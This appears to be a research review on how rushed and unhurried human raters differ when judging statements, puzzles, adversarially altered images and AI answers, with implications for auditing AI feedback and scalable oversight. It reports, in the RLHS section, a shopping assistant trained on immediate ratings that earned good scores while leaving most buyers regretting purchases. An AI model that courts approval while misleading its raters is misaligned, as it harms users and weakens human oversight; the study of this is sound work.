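In the first experiment, 70 students guessed whether a man or a woman had written each of 80 trivia statements, which made them read the statements without judging whether they were true. After five minutes of other work, they judged 80 statements true or false, half of them repeated and half new. Everyone had three seconds to read each statement. The hurried group then had 650 milliseconds to answer, while the unhurried group had no time limit and was told to think carefully. Overall, the students judged 61% of repeated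 statements and 51% of new ones to be true. The figure for repeated statements was nearly the same in both groups, at 62.2% for the hurried group and 60.7% for the unhurried group.

These statements were obscure (one was about how long a wombat takes to digest a meal), so perhaps the unhurried students had nothing useful to think about. The second experiment, with 149 students, therefore added statements that most people could classify correctly. It also used recordings instead of text, so that people couldn't read faster under pressure, and allowed one second for an answer. The third, with 98 students, rephrased the repeated statements so that people couldn't recognise them from the first few words. It also gave each hurried student a time limit shorter than their response times in 80% of earlier trials.

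The truth effect appeared again in both experiments, and time pressure didn't increase it for easy or difficult statements. Across all three experiments, the effect averaged 0.45 standard deviations under pressure and 0.54 without it. This difference is well within what chance would produce, and it is in the opposite direction to the prediction.

In the second experiment, hurried students judged 56% of all statements to be true, compared with 52% for the unhurried group. Time pressure made them more likely to call a statement true, but no worse at telling true statements from false ones.

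One likely reason extra time helped with headlines but not with repeated statements is that someone reading a headline can ask whether the event is plausible or who would benefit from the story. With an isolated trivia statement, people either know the fact or don't, and whatever they know seems to come to mind within a second. The time limits were also less severe than they look, because a recording in the second experiment lasted about four seconds and people could form an opinion before it ended. The Mannheim students also didn't have to memorise dots. An earlier experiment on repeated statements asked some people to remember a string of letters. The truth effect was slightly smaller among people who didn't have that task and were told to be careful, so mental load may affect these judgments even if time pressure doesn't.

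If familiarity sways fast and slow raters equally, both will approve the errors it causes, so an audit will miss them.

### Slowing people down or speeding them up

Fast and slow judgments can differ because reflection improves judgment or because haste impairs it. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, separated these effects by including a group that worked at its own pace. They gave 1,706 people twelve statistics problems with tempting wrong answers. The best-known problem describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. That is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

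The researchers told the fast group to give the first answer that came to mind and the slow group to reflect deeply before answering, but set no time limits. Another group could earn a 50-cent bonus for solving a randomly chosen problem correctly. All the groups got the same problems, but each was made up of different people.

| Group | Typical time per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer fast | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
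| Own pace | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Paid for accuracy | 35 seconds | 60.6% |
| Told to reflect | 41 seconds | 61.6% |

People who hurried scored 6.7 percentage points lower than those who worked at their own pace, and this loss was clear in every analysis. Those who reflected scored only 2.7 points higher. That gain was statistically reliable in some analyses but not in others, and it shrank when Lawson and colleagues accounted for the slow group happening to know slightly more statistics. If they had compared only the fast and slow groups, they would have found a 9.4-point gap and could easily have credited all of it to reflection.

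Knowing the statistical rules made a much bigger difference. At least a day earlier, participants had answered two simple questions about each rule. In one, they ranked the chances that Sally's car is green, that it has Bluetooth speakers, and that it is green and has Bluetooth speakers. In the own-pace group, people who had answered both questions about a rule correctly solved 68.5% of the problems that depended on it, compared with 26.5% for people who had missed both.

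Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short questions with tempting wrong answers, also predicted success. People with the lowest score solved 42.0% of the problems, and people with the highest solved 70.4%. One extra point on the test went with about the same difference in accuracy as being told to think slowly instead of fast. These comparisons are between different people, so teaching someone a rule might not help as much as the figures suggest. Still, people who don't know a rule presumably can't apply it, however long they think.

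The experiment found no sign that reflection helped most when people knew the relevant rule. Haste may have done more harm to people who knew the rule than to those who didn't, but that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The slow group took only about eight seconds longer per problem than the own-pace group. Lawson and colleagues doubt that slowing down more would have helped, citing an experiment in Nairobi that offered people a month's salary for correct answers. Participants took about 40% longer but did no better on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people already know the simple arithmetic this test requires, so extra effort can help.

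In another group, which used the two-response design, accuracy rose from 50.7% on the first answer to 59.1% on the second. The second answers were no less accurate than those of the own-pace group, so there was little sign that a hasty first answer had made the second worse. Their accuracy was slightly below the 61.6% scored by people who had only reflected, but that difference was no longer significant after adjusting for knowledge of the rules.

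For companies that employ raters, these results suggest that removing a time limit that rushes people is more useful than telling unhurried people to think harder. Statistics puzzles are a special case, though, because people given extra time had no program to run or source to read.

### Images altered to fool machines

Nobody had optimised the headlines, trivia or statistics problems for approval, but researchers have done something similar with photographs. An adversarial image is one altered to make a machine misclassify it. For example, a computer can repeatedly make small changes to the pixels in a photograph of a cat, each chosen to increase an image classifier's confidence that the photograph shows a dog. To a person, the result usually looks like the same cat with some noise on top.

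Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool classifiers can also fool people. They couldn't optimise images against a human brain, so they optimised them against ten classifiers at once and added a blurring step to imitate the eye. RLHF similarly optimises against a reward model in place of people.

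The 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. A rapid series of random patterns followed, to interrupt further visual processing. Participants then had more than two seconds to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, so the experiment limited their viewing time but gave them reasonable time to decide.

The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale, which is enough to make a picture harder to recognise. To control for this, the researchers also turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to a picture. The upside-down alteration distorted the picture by the same amount but had almost no effect on classifiers. On average, people made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes than for pets and vegetables.

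In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might see a picture of an aeroplane that the computer had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the target category more often than chance, so the alteration did more than make the pictures unclear.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that people with unlimited time aren't fooled by the altered images, but their evidence is thin. They invite readers to look at the pictures, and they emailed 13 participants about a single image, a spider that many people had taken for a snake when they saw it briefly. They also found that the alterations clearly influenced people's fastest answers but not their slowest. However, people chose how quickly to answer, so this difference doesn't show that having more time reduced the influence.

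*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, included a better test. Its first experiment has the same number of participants in each group as the earlier study, so it probably reuses that data and isn't an independent replication. In that experiment, the alterations raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points above the rate for the upside-down version. The team then recruited 50 people online to do the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the comparison pictures.

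The 4.6-point gap isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the participants were different and the experiment with brief viewing also included spiders, snakes and vegetables. But some of the effect persisted when people had unlimited time to look. The researchers suggest that these fairly strong alterations may hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. If so, looking for longer wouldn't reveal them.

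Veerabadran and colleagues also tested fainter alterations, of 2 to 16 steps, in three experiments with nearly 400 people each. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a particular thing. In one experiment, that thing had nothing to do with what the photograph showed. People might see two copies of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the clearer picture.

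In this experiment, people chose the copy that the computer had altered towards the named category about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the faintest alterations, they chose it only 52% of the time, while a classifier not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. When people saw a single altered picture and had to say what it showed, they made relatively few mistakes, even with the strongest alterations.

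The side-by-side task resembles comparing two AI answers of equal quality. Raters may respond to a slight cue there too, even with extra time.

The results may not apply to every kind of altered image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with classifiers was weak, varied greatly between images, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answers on offer. The researchers think much of the agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. That explanation seems less likely for alterations of only two steps, which leave little to guess from, but the experiments do show that the choice of pictures can determine how easily people seem to be fooled.

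### When more thought makes a verdict worse

Extra time improved the average judgment in some of these experiments and made little difference in others. But these net changes don't show how many people reasoned their way from a correct answer to a wrong one. Lawson and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the relevant rule may use the extra time to apply a bad rule of thumb more carefully.

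Explaining a preference can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked students to taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with trained tasters' ratings than other students' ratings did. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. The experiment varied whether students analysed their reasons, not how long they had to decide, and it is debatable whether trained tasters' ratings are the right standard for students' preferences.

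The finding still matters for auditors who ask slow raters for written reasons. A rater who must explain which of two answers reads better may start to favour whatever is easiest to name, such as length or the number of examples. An auditor could test this by asking only half of the slow raters for reasons.

Making people deliberate for too long can also harm their decisions. Some earlier research had suggested that people make better complex decisions after thinking about something else for a while. Lawson and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Payne and others, which traced this apparent advantage to the comparison group, whose decisions suffered because they had to deliberate for much longer than they normally would. When people could stop as soon as they were ready, they did as well as those who had been distracted. A slow condition should therefore allow extra time without forcing raters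 to use all of it.

Extra time can also have a different effect when an AI system gives people advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people agreed with an AI's suggestions more often when they had longer to make their final decision. More agreement is good only if the suggestions are right, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether the extra time helped. People may have used it to check the suggestions or to find reasons for accepting them.

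Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and made some kinds more helpful than others. People who tended to rely too much on the AI also used it differently from those who didn't. A time limit that suits some raters may therefore be wrong for others, even when they see the same advice.

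Raters judging an AI answer are in a similar position, because the answer often includes arguments for accepting it. Extra time makes their verdicts worse if it leads them to approve more wrong answers than the retest control would predict.

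## Estimates and political claims judged three times by the same person

In 2018, Evans and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the research organisation Ought published an early AI safety project that recorded how a person's judgment of a single item changed over several minutes. They hoped to use quick judgments to predict slow ones, which are more reliable but cost far more to collect, rather than to audit the quick ones.

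Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. The student would like recommendations from someone who has checked the lecturer's sources, but a website must rely mostly on clicks and likes, and a lecture full of errors can look useful at first glance. A single slow judgment could take five hours of thought and research, so collecting millions of them would not be feasible. The researchers proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model on both to predict what a person would conclude after proper thought.

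In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk about the project's pilot, Evans explained how the work relates to safety. An AI system could aim for whatever people would approve of after, say, five days of deliberation. Training it on signals that are easier to collect, such as quick judgments or advertising revenue, may work well at first because they are correlated with the slow judgments. Evans warned that a system optimised for them would eventually diverge from what people would approve of on reflection.

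### Two tasks and three deadlines

In the first task, people answered questions that required estimating and comparing quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They weren't allowed to look anything up. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The correct answers for this task came from fact-checkers at PolitiFact.

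People answered with a probability between 0 (definitely false) and 1 (definitely true). For an estimate, they had 15 seconds to give a fast judgment, another 60 seconds to change it if they wished, and another 180 seconds to give a slow judgment. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

The researchers collected 18,577 judgments of estimates from 619 people and 7,974 judgments of claims from 594 people. Each person judged each item three times, so there are about 6,200 complete sets of three judgments for estimates and 2,650 for claims. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer.

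The participants were all volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and Ought offered them feedback on their accuracy. They had no financial reason to rush, but they were probably keener than most paid raters.

### More accurate, but often too confident

Slow judgments were more accurate on average, though the improvement was smaller than the researchers had hoped. Many people first answered 50% and then became more confident in one direction or the other. Confident first answers were less likely to change.

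The pilot shows the size of the improvement more clearly. It had 500 questions for each task, and its participants were paid and had four deadlines instead of three. For estimates, accuracy rose from 59% after 5 seconds to 79% after 320 seconds. For claims, it rose from 56% after 20 seconds to 65% after 540 seconds. Thinking alone therefore helped more with the estimates than thinking and searching did with the claims.

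Most changes of mind came early. Among answers to claims, 12% crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth, although the fourth was the longest. For estimates, the figures were 13%, 13% and 6%. These percentages exclude people who moved from exactly 50% to an opinion. An audit that accepts only "correct" or "incorrect" would force those people to guess at first, and many would later change their answers.

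Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure people were. The researchers scored each answer by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gives 90% to one side of every claim and is right 65% of the time scores $0.65 \times 0.1^2 + 0.35 \times 0.9^2 = 0.29$, which is worse than never taking a side. Similarly, people in the pilot judged claims more accurately with more time, but their squared error tended to rise because their confidence grew too fast.

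People were similarly overconfident in the main study. For comparison, the researchers predicted people's slow answers by assuming that everyone ended up certain of the truth. The error of that prediction equals the squared error of the slow answers themselves, which was 0.242 for claims and 0.216 for estimates. Always answering 50% would give a squared error of 0.25, so people did barely better than that on claims, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine.

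People had still learned something, since the published figures imply that the average slow answer gave about 65% probability to the correct side of a claim. But a typical answer was 37 percentage points away from 50%, which was too confident given how often people were wrong. Moving every answer halfway to 50% would have reduced the squared error from 0.242 to about 0.21. An auditor who records only approvals and rejections would miss this overconfidence, so it's worth asking raters how sure they are at both speeds.

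### Predicting the slow answers

The models had to predict slow answers that the researchers had held back. A model's score was the squared difference between its prediction and the person's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

| | Estimates | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best model | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best model with few slow judgments to learn from | 0.112 | 0.127 |

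The best model's error was 29% lower than that of a constant guess for estimates, but only 10% lower for claims. The model pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. More elaborate neural networks did worse, and on estimates they were hardly better than the constant guess.

Despite these results, a person's fast judgment could still be a good predictor of their slow one. For each slow judgment in the test, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgment from the training data, and removed the fast judgment too with 80% probability. The models therefore usually had to predict a person's slow judgment from other people's answers. This explains why they could predict so poorly even though the researchers complained that fast and slow judgments were too similar.

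The last row of the table supports the original idea better. In that test, 90% of the training examples had only a fast judgment and another 7% had a fast and a medium one, but the best models kept about two-thirds of their advantage over the constant guess. Faster judgments could replace many slow ones, although the models' advantage on claims was small to begin with.

### What the researchers thought went wrong

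Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their data had limits. They recommended using tasks that need more research than these did and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little, because people won't make an effort that seems unlikely to help.

The models also couldn't separate skill from luck. The best two-thirds of participants may all have been equally good, which would have left the models no useful differences between people to learn from. More answers per person, some practice questions, and richer responses would have helped. A probability about a true-or-false question carries little information when most answers are near 100% for easy questions and near 50% for hard ones. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the models also couldn't learn which kinds of question people find difficult.

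In a third task, machine learning researchers judged how useful they found particular papers. These judgments were the closest to the preferences raters express about AI answers, but too few volunteers took part.

Some of these problems matter less for an audit. An auditor wants to know how much verdicts change, so a small difference between fast and slow judgments is still an informative result, as long as the experiment gave people a fair chance to change their minds.

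### The data as an audit

It isn't clear that this experiment did. People revised an answer they had given moments earlier, so anchoring may have kept them from changing some confident answers. A separate group that answered only once, like the one in the headline experiment, would have helped show how many.

People could also stop early, and in the pilot most used much less time than they were allowed. The results therefore measure the effect of offering more time, which a company would want to know before relaxing its deadlines, but not the effect of eight minutes of actual checking.

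The experiment also had no retest control, so some of the changes may be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, found a rater who gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Answers given within a few minutes of each other probably vary less than that, but we can't tell from this experiment how much less.

The most important difference from an audit of optimised outputs is that nobody wrote these questions to mislead participants. Politicians do try to persuade people, but participants saw a short statement without the supporting arguments and statistics that an AI answer can supply. They were typically uncertain at first, so this experiment offers little evidence about how often people withdraw a confident approval. The best place to look for such reversals would be the questions with average squared errors above 0.25, which the researchers call counter-intuitive.

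### When people learn how the advice turned out

In more recent experiments, people rated an AI system's advice twice, with new information in between. For *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model played the customers during training.

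The researchers then tested the assistants with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products' hidden features. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Regret rate |
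|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two assistants were almost equal, even though one assistant was much worse. These ratings clearly correlated with how well people's purchases served them only for the assistant trained on outcomes. With about 100 people per assistant, the study could have missed a weak correlation for the other assistant. Still, the results support Evans's warning, because quick ratings were a poor guide to later ones for the assistant trained on quick ratings.

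Being asked twice can't explain the drop, since the other assistant's ratings stayed level. But the experiment changed what people knew, not how long they had to think. Some buyers' ratings may also have reflected their disappointment with the product.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people's real conversations with AI systems. Participants installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their chats, and asked again when they opened an email that seemed related. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

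Among 71 pairs of ratings, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8 (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings also fell more often than they rose, 20 against 3, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers call their findings exploratory. They had no retest control, and they tested five kinds of rating, so one result just below 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

### Combining many fast verdicts with a few slow ones

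Neither experiment built a model to predict a person's later rating from the earlier one. Other researchers have pursued the easier goal of estimating the average expensive rating. The basic method collects a cheap rating for every output and an expensive one for a random sample, then corrects the cheap average by the typical difference:

$$\text{estimated slow approval} = \bar f_{\text{all}} + \overline{(s-f)}_{\text{sample}},$$

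where $f$ is the fast verdict and $s$ the slow one, each counted as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If raters approve 55% of all outputs when judging quickly, and approval falls by 20 points in the sample, the estimate is 35%.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies the cheap rater's overall error as one factor in whether such methods help. In the invented audit with a 40% flip rate, the difference between the fast and slow verdicts has a variance of $0.40 - 0.20^2 = 0.36$, while the slow verdicts alone have a variance of $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.23$. The auditor would therefore get a more precise estimate by ignoring the fast verdicts. Even giving them the ideal weight would reduce the variance by only about 6% compared with ignoring them.

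The paper also studies rules for choosing which items get the expensive rating, which can work better when the cheap rater's errors are concentrated in particular items. The volunteers' answers changed most on items they were unsure about, which suggests re-judging those items. But a misleading answer is likely to get confident approvals, which this rule would skip, so an auditor should also re-judge a random share of those.

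*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) addresses how many expensive labels to buy when a language model supplies the cheap scores. The best ratio of expensive labels to cheap scores is

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S\,\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2}{c_Y\,\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}},$$

where $c_S$ and $c_Y$ are the costs of a cheap score and an expensive label, $\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2$ reflects the uncertainty in the correction, and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$ reflects the variation between prompts. If the two kinds of uncertainty are equal and an expensive label costs 16 times as much, a quarter of the items should get one. In the paper's own example, 5% of 1,000 prompts had expensive labels when the best share was about 17%.

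When an evaluator compares several models, the formula favours buying more expensive labels, because one correction can be used for all the models. This saves money only if the same correction is right for each model. The two shopping assistants had nearly identical immediate ratings, but a correction learned from the better one would have overestimated the other's later rating by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

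## Reading questions answered in 45 seconds, in five minutes and without a limit

Evans and colleagues offered people extra minutes, but many didn't use them. Reading tests allow a stricter comparison, because nobody can read a long passage in 45 seconds, and someone who has read it carefully can usually answer questions about it. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people answer the same questions with and without a time limit. They were building a test for language models, not studying raters, and they used people under time pressure to find questions that skimming couldn't answer.

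### Forty seconds to skim and five to answer

The passages are mostly old science fiction stories and magazine articles. They average about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Freelance writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, wrote questions with four possible answers.

Five people answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked before pressing a button that revealed the passage. After 40 seconds of skimming or keyword searching, the passage disappeared and they had 5 seconds left to choose. A missing answer counted as wrong. Another three to five people read the whole passage without a time limit and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

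Both groups came from a pool of 45 online workers who had passed a reading test, so they were probably about equally able. But the conditions differed in pay as well as time. Unhurried readers earned a bonus of 50 cents for each good answer, instead of 20.

Hurried readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They seem to have been trying, since they got 83.8% right on easy questions the researchers had mixed in, such as who spoke a certain line.

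Unhurried readers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, but that answer had been decided by a majority vote of those same readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues therefore gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, whose votes didn't affect the answer key. The new readers' majority answer was right on 93.5% of these questions. The hurried readers' majority answer had been right on only about half of the full collection.

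Hurried readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% of questions answered correctly in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned how to search. Some of the gain may have come from the researchers removing weak performers and raising the pay after the first round. Still, a gain of 19 points under the same time limit shows that practice could have a large effect in an audit.

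### Questions chosen because hurried people failed them

The question writers earned an extra $1.20 for each question that most hurried readers got wrong and that unhurried readers found clear and answered as the writer intended. Between rounds, the writers learned which of their wrong options had been most tempting. As a result, the collection as a whole is harder to answer by skimming than ordinary reading questions.

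Pang and colleagues then called a question hard if fewer than three of its five hurried readers answered it correctly. Hard questions make up 49.9% of the final 6,737. The majority answer from the new unhurried readers was correct for 89.1% of the hard questions in their sample and 97.0% of the others.

Because of regression to the mean, the rise to 89.1% on the hard half overstates the effect of time. By definition, the hurried majority got all of these questions wrong, but it got some of them wrong only through bad luck.

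Suppose every question were equally difficult, with each hurried reader having a 48.2% chance of answering it correctly. The share of questions with two or fewer correct answers out of five would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.482^k\,0.518^{5-k} \approx 0.53.$$

Chance alone would therefore label 53% of the questions hard, slightly more than the real figure. Only 31% of the hurried answers to those questions would be correct. But five new people answering the same questions in a hurry would get 48% right, because the questions would be no harder than the rest. An auditor who compared the original 31% with an unhurried score would overstate the effect of time by 17 points.

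The real questions did differ in difficulty. The new readers scored 89.1% on the hard half and 97.0% on the rest, a gap too large to be likely due to chance, and the language models that Pang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard half. People can answer most of the hard questions if they read the passage, so faulty questions don't explain many of the hurried failures. But we don't know how well new hurried readers would do on the hard half, because nobody tested them. The comparison across all the questions, about 50% against 93%, avoids this problem.

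The final collection also excludes 11.6% of the original questions, mostly because readers with no time limit couldn't agree on an answer or thought the question was unclear. Real AI outputs include many such cases, and extra time would settle a smaller share of them than of the questions that were kept.

### Five minutes and an unreliable assistant

Researchers later used QuALITY questions in several experiments on debate, and Bowman and colleagues used them for the first sandwiching experiment. Cotra had set out sandwiching a year earlier in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She wanted researchers to practise supervising a superintelligent model on a small scale, by working with models that were already better than most people at something.

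Her example was medical advice. GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time, had been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and online nonsense. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from such a model without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. If the method works reliably, people might trust it on questions no doctor could check.

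Bowman and colleagues had five people answer reading questions from QuALITY, with five minutes per question. Another five answered exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology, without a time limit. The exam questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions at levels from secondary school to professional practice. Nobody could search the web. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes, then another 100 alone.

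Participants were answering questions, not rating outputs, but when they had the assistant's help, much of their work was deciding whether to believe it. Each person answered different questions under the two conditions, so a flip rate can't be calculated. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors can't do. This seems to have made little difference, since their accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

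| Who answered | Exams: correct | Exams: calibration error | Reading: correct | Reading: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 10 | 50.0% | 15 |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Assistant, best method | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People with assistant | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| People with assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |

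The assistant alone did best when it wrote 20 lines of reasoning for each question and gave the answer from the one that a reward model scored highest. People working with the assistant beat this by about 10 points on both tasks. They still scored below the published estimates of 90% for experts on the exams and 93.5% for unhurried readers on QuALITY.

For each answer, participants also chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% to 100%. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a confidence level and the share of answers at that level that were correct. Help from the assistant reduced this error on reading questions but doubled it on exams.

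Hurried readers working alone were underconfident, with an average confidence of 38% but an accuracy of 48.6%. The assistant raised their confidence to 75%, close to their new accuracy. On exam questions, people working alone were already well calibrated, but the assistant raised their confidence by 26 points and their accuracy by only 18. Even at the highest confidence the scale allowed, the combined vote was wrong on 12% of reading questions and 19% of exam questions. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw people accept a false claim because it sounded confident and plausible.

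### Very different results under the same limit

The table leaves out one person from each group. Alone with the passage for five minutes, one participant answered 89% of the reading questions correctly, while the other four averaged 49%. On exams, one scored 84% and the others 57%. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because they did better than the assistant, and sandwiching requires people who need the assistant's help. The researchers couldn't completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested unusual talents for speed-reading and trivia.

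Including the fast reader would have raised the average for people working alone from 49% to about 57%. The researchers acknowledge that excluding people who do well without help also makes it harder to notice when help is useless or harmful.

A five-minute limit therefore doesn't put every rater in an audit under the same conditions. The fast reader did nearly as well as people with no limit, while the other four were presumably guessing on many questions. Auditors should report results for each rater and recruit many more than five.

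Comparing the studies is also risky, because their readers differed in more than the time they had. Pang's readers got 48.2% right in 45 seconds, and Bowman's got 48.6% right in five minutes. But Pang's readers had passed a test, earned money for correct answers and had many rounds of practice, while Bowman's had no bonus for accuracy and their average excludes the best reader. The similar scores therefore don't show that the extra time made no difference. Measuring its effect would require assigning readers at random to the two limits.

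### Missing time and missing knowledge

Researchers can use a short time limit as a convenient substitute for a lack of expertise. Hurrying ordinary people can turn them into weak supervisors, and the same kind of people can write the answer key when they have enough time, so no specialists are needed. But hurried readers are in a different situation from people who don't know a subject, and the experiment included both.

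Hurried readers get nearly everything right once the time limit is removed. People answering exam questions on their own got only 57.2% right, even without a time limit. As with the statistics problems, extra time does little to help people who don't know the subject.

Hurried readers can also check much of what an assistant tells them. Bowman's participants learned to ask for a quotation and then search the passage for it. Those answering exam questions had no passage to search, so they could only look for contradictions, for example by clearing the conversation and asking about each option separately. This would not have revealed a wrong answer that the assistant gave consistently.

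On exams, combining the answers of the four people working alone by vote raised accuracy by about 9 points, perhaps because they knew different things. On reading questions, it raised accuracy by little more than 1 point, as you might expect if none of them had read most of the story. With four people and 100 questions, though, the difference could be partly luck.

So a time limit is a fair substitute when anyone could find the errors, such as an invented quotation, by looking long enough. For mistakes in medicine or law, it probably makes supervision look too easy. Questions that specialists write to be hard for outsiders test missing knowledge more directly.

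Good supervision may also explain less of the exam results than it appears to. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found that people sent the assistant fewer messages before correct answers (an average of 4.5) than before wrong ones (5.6). A repeat of the experiment by Bowman's team showed the same pattern, but the reading questions didn't. People chose how long to chat, so the pattern doesn't show that long conversations did any harm. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't.

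A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could achieve. Suppose people know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. An unassisted score of 57.2% then implies that $k$ is about 0.43. If they now copy the assistant instead of guessing, and it is right on a share $m$ of those questions, their accuracy becomes

$$k + (1-k)\,m = 0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76.$$

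The real figure was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the assistant probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and people can't always tell which answers they know. But people could have reached the exam result without ever catching the assistant in a mistake. For reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, while people achieved 76.8%, so real checking may explain more of that result.

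The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over the model alone is $k(1-m)$, or 18 points in Bowman's exam experiment. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the advantage would be 2 points.

### When the model knows more than its supervisors

Recchia and colleagues tested people on subjects they knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first study, 192 people gave their own answer, chatted with a language model for several minutes, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy it every time.

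The second study comes closer to a re-judging audit because the same people judged the same AI answers twice. After recording a first guess, 106 freelancers read a written answer by GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and said how likely each option was to be correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave their probabilities again, so they had both more time and more references for the second judgment.

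Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did notice some difference. Recchia and colleagues attribute the remaining rise in confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and people may have trusted its conclusion more whenever they could confirm any of them. The researchers offered the last 39 people a bonus of $15 per correct answer, but this didn't prevent the effect.

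Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. At 20 minutes per question, the 48 questions took each person about 16 hours, and final accuracy was no better than GPT-4's own. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have raised accuracy.

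Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the other groups. Their standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Seeing GPT-4's answer seems to have helped the weakest participants and held back the best. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this result needs repeating.

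If a rater doubts a wrong answer at first and accepts it after 20 minutes of research, an audit without independent labels would count the doubt as a hasty mistake. Showing people both sides may help. In the first study, participants who read the model's arguments for each option before chatting with it were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

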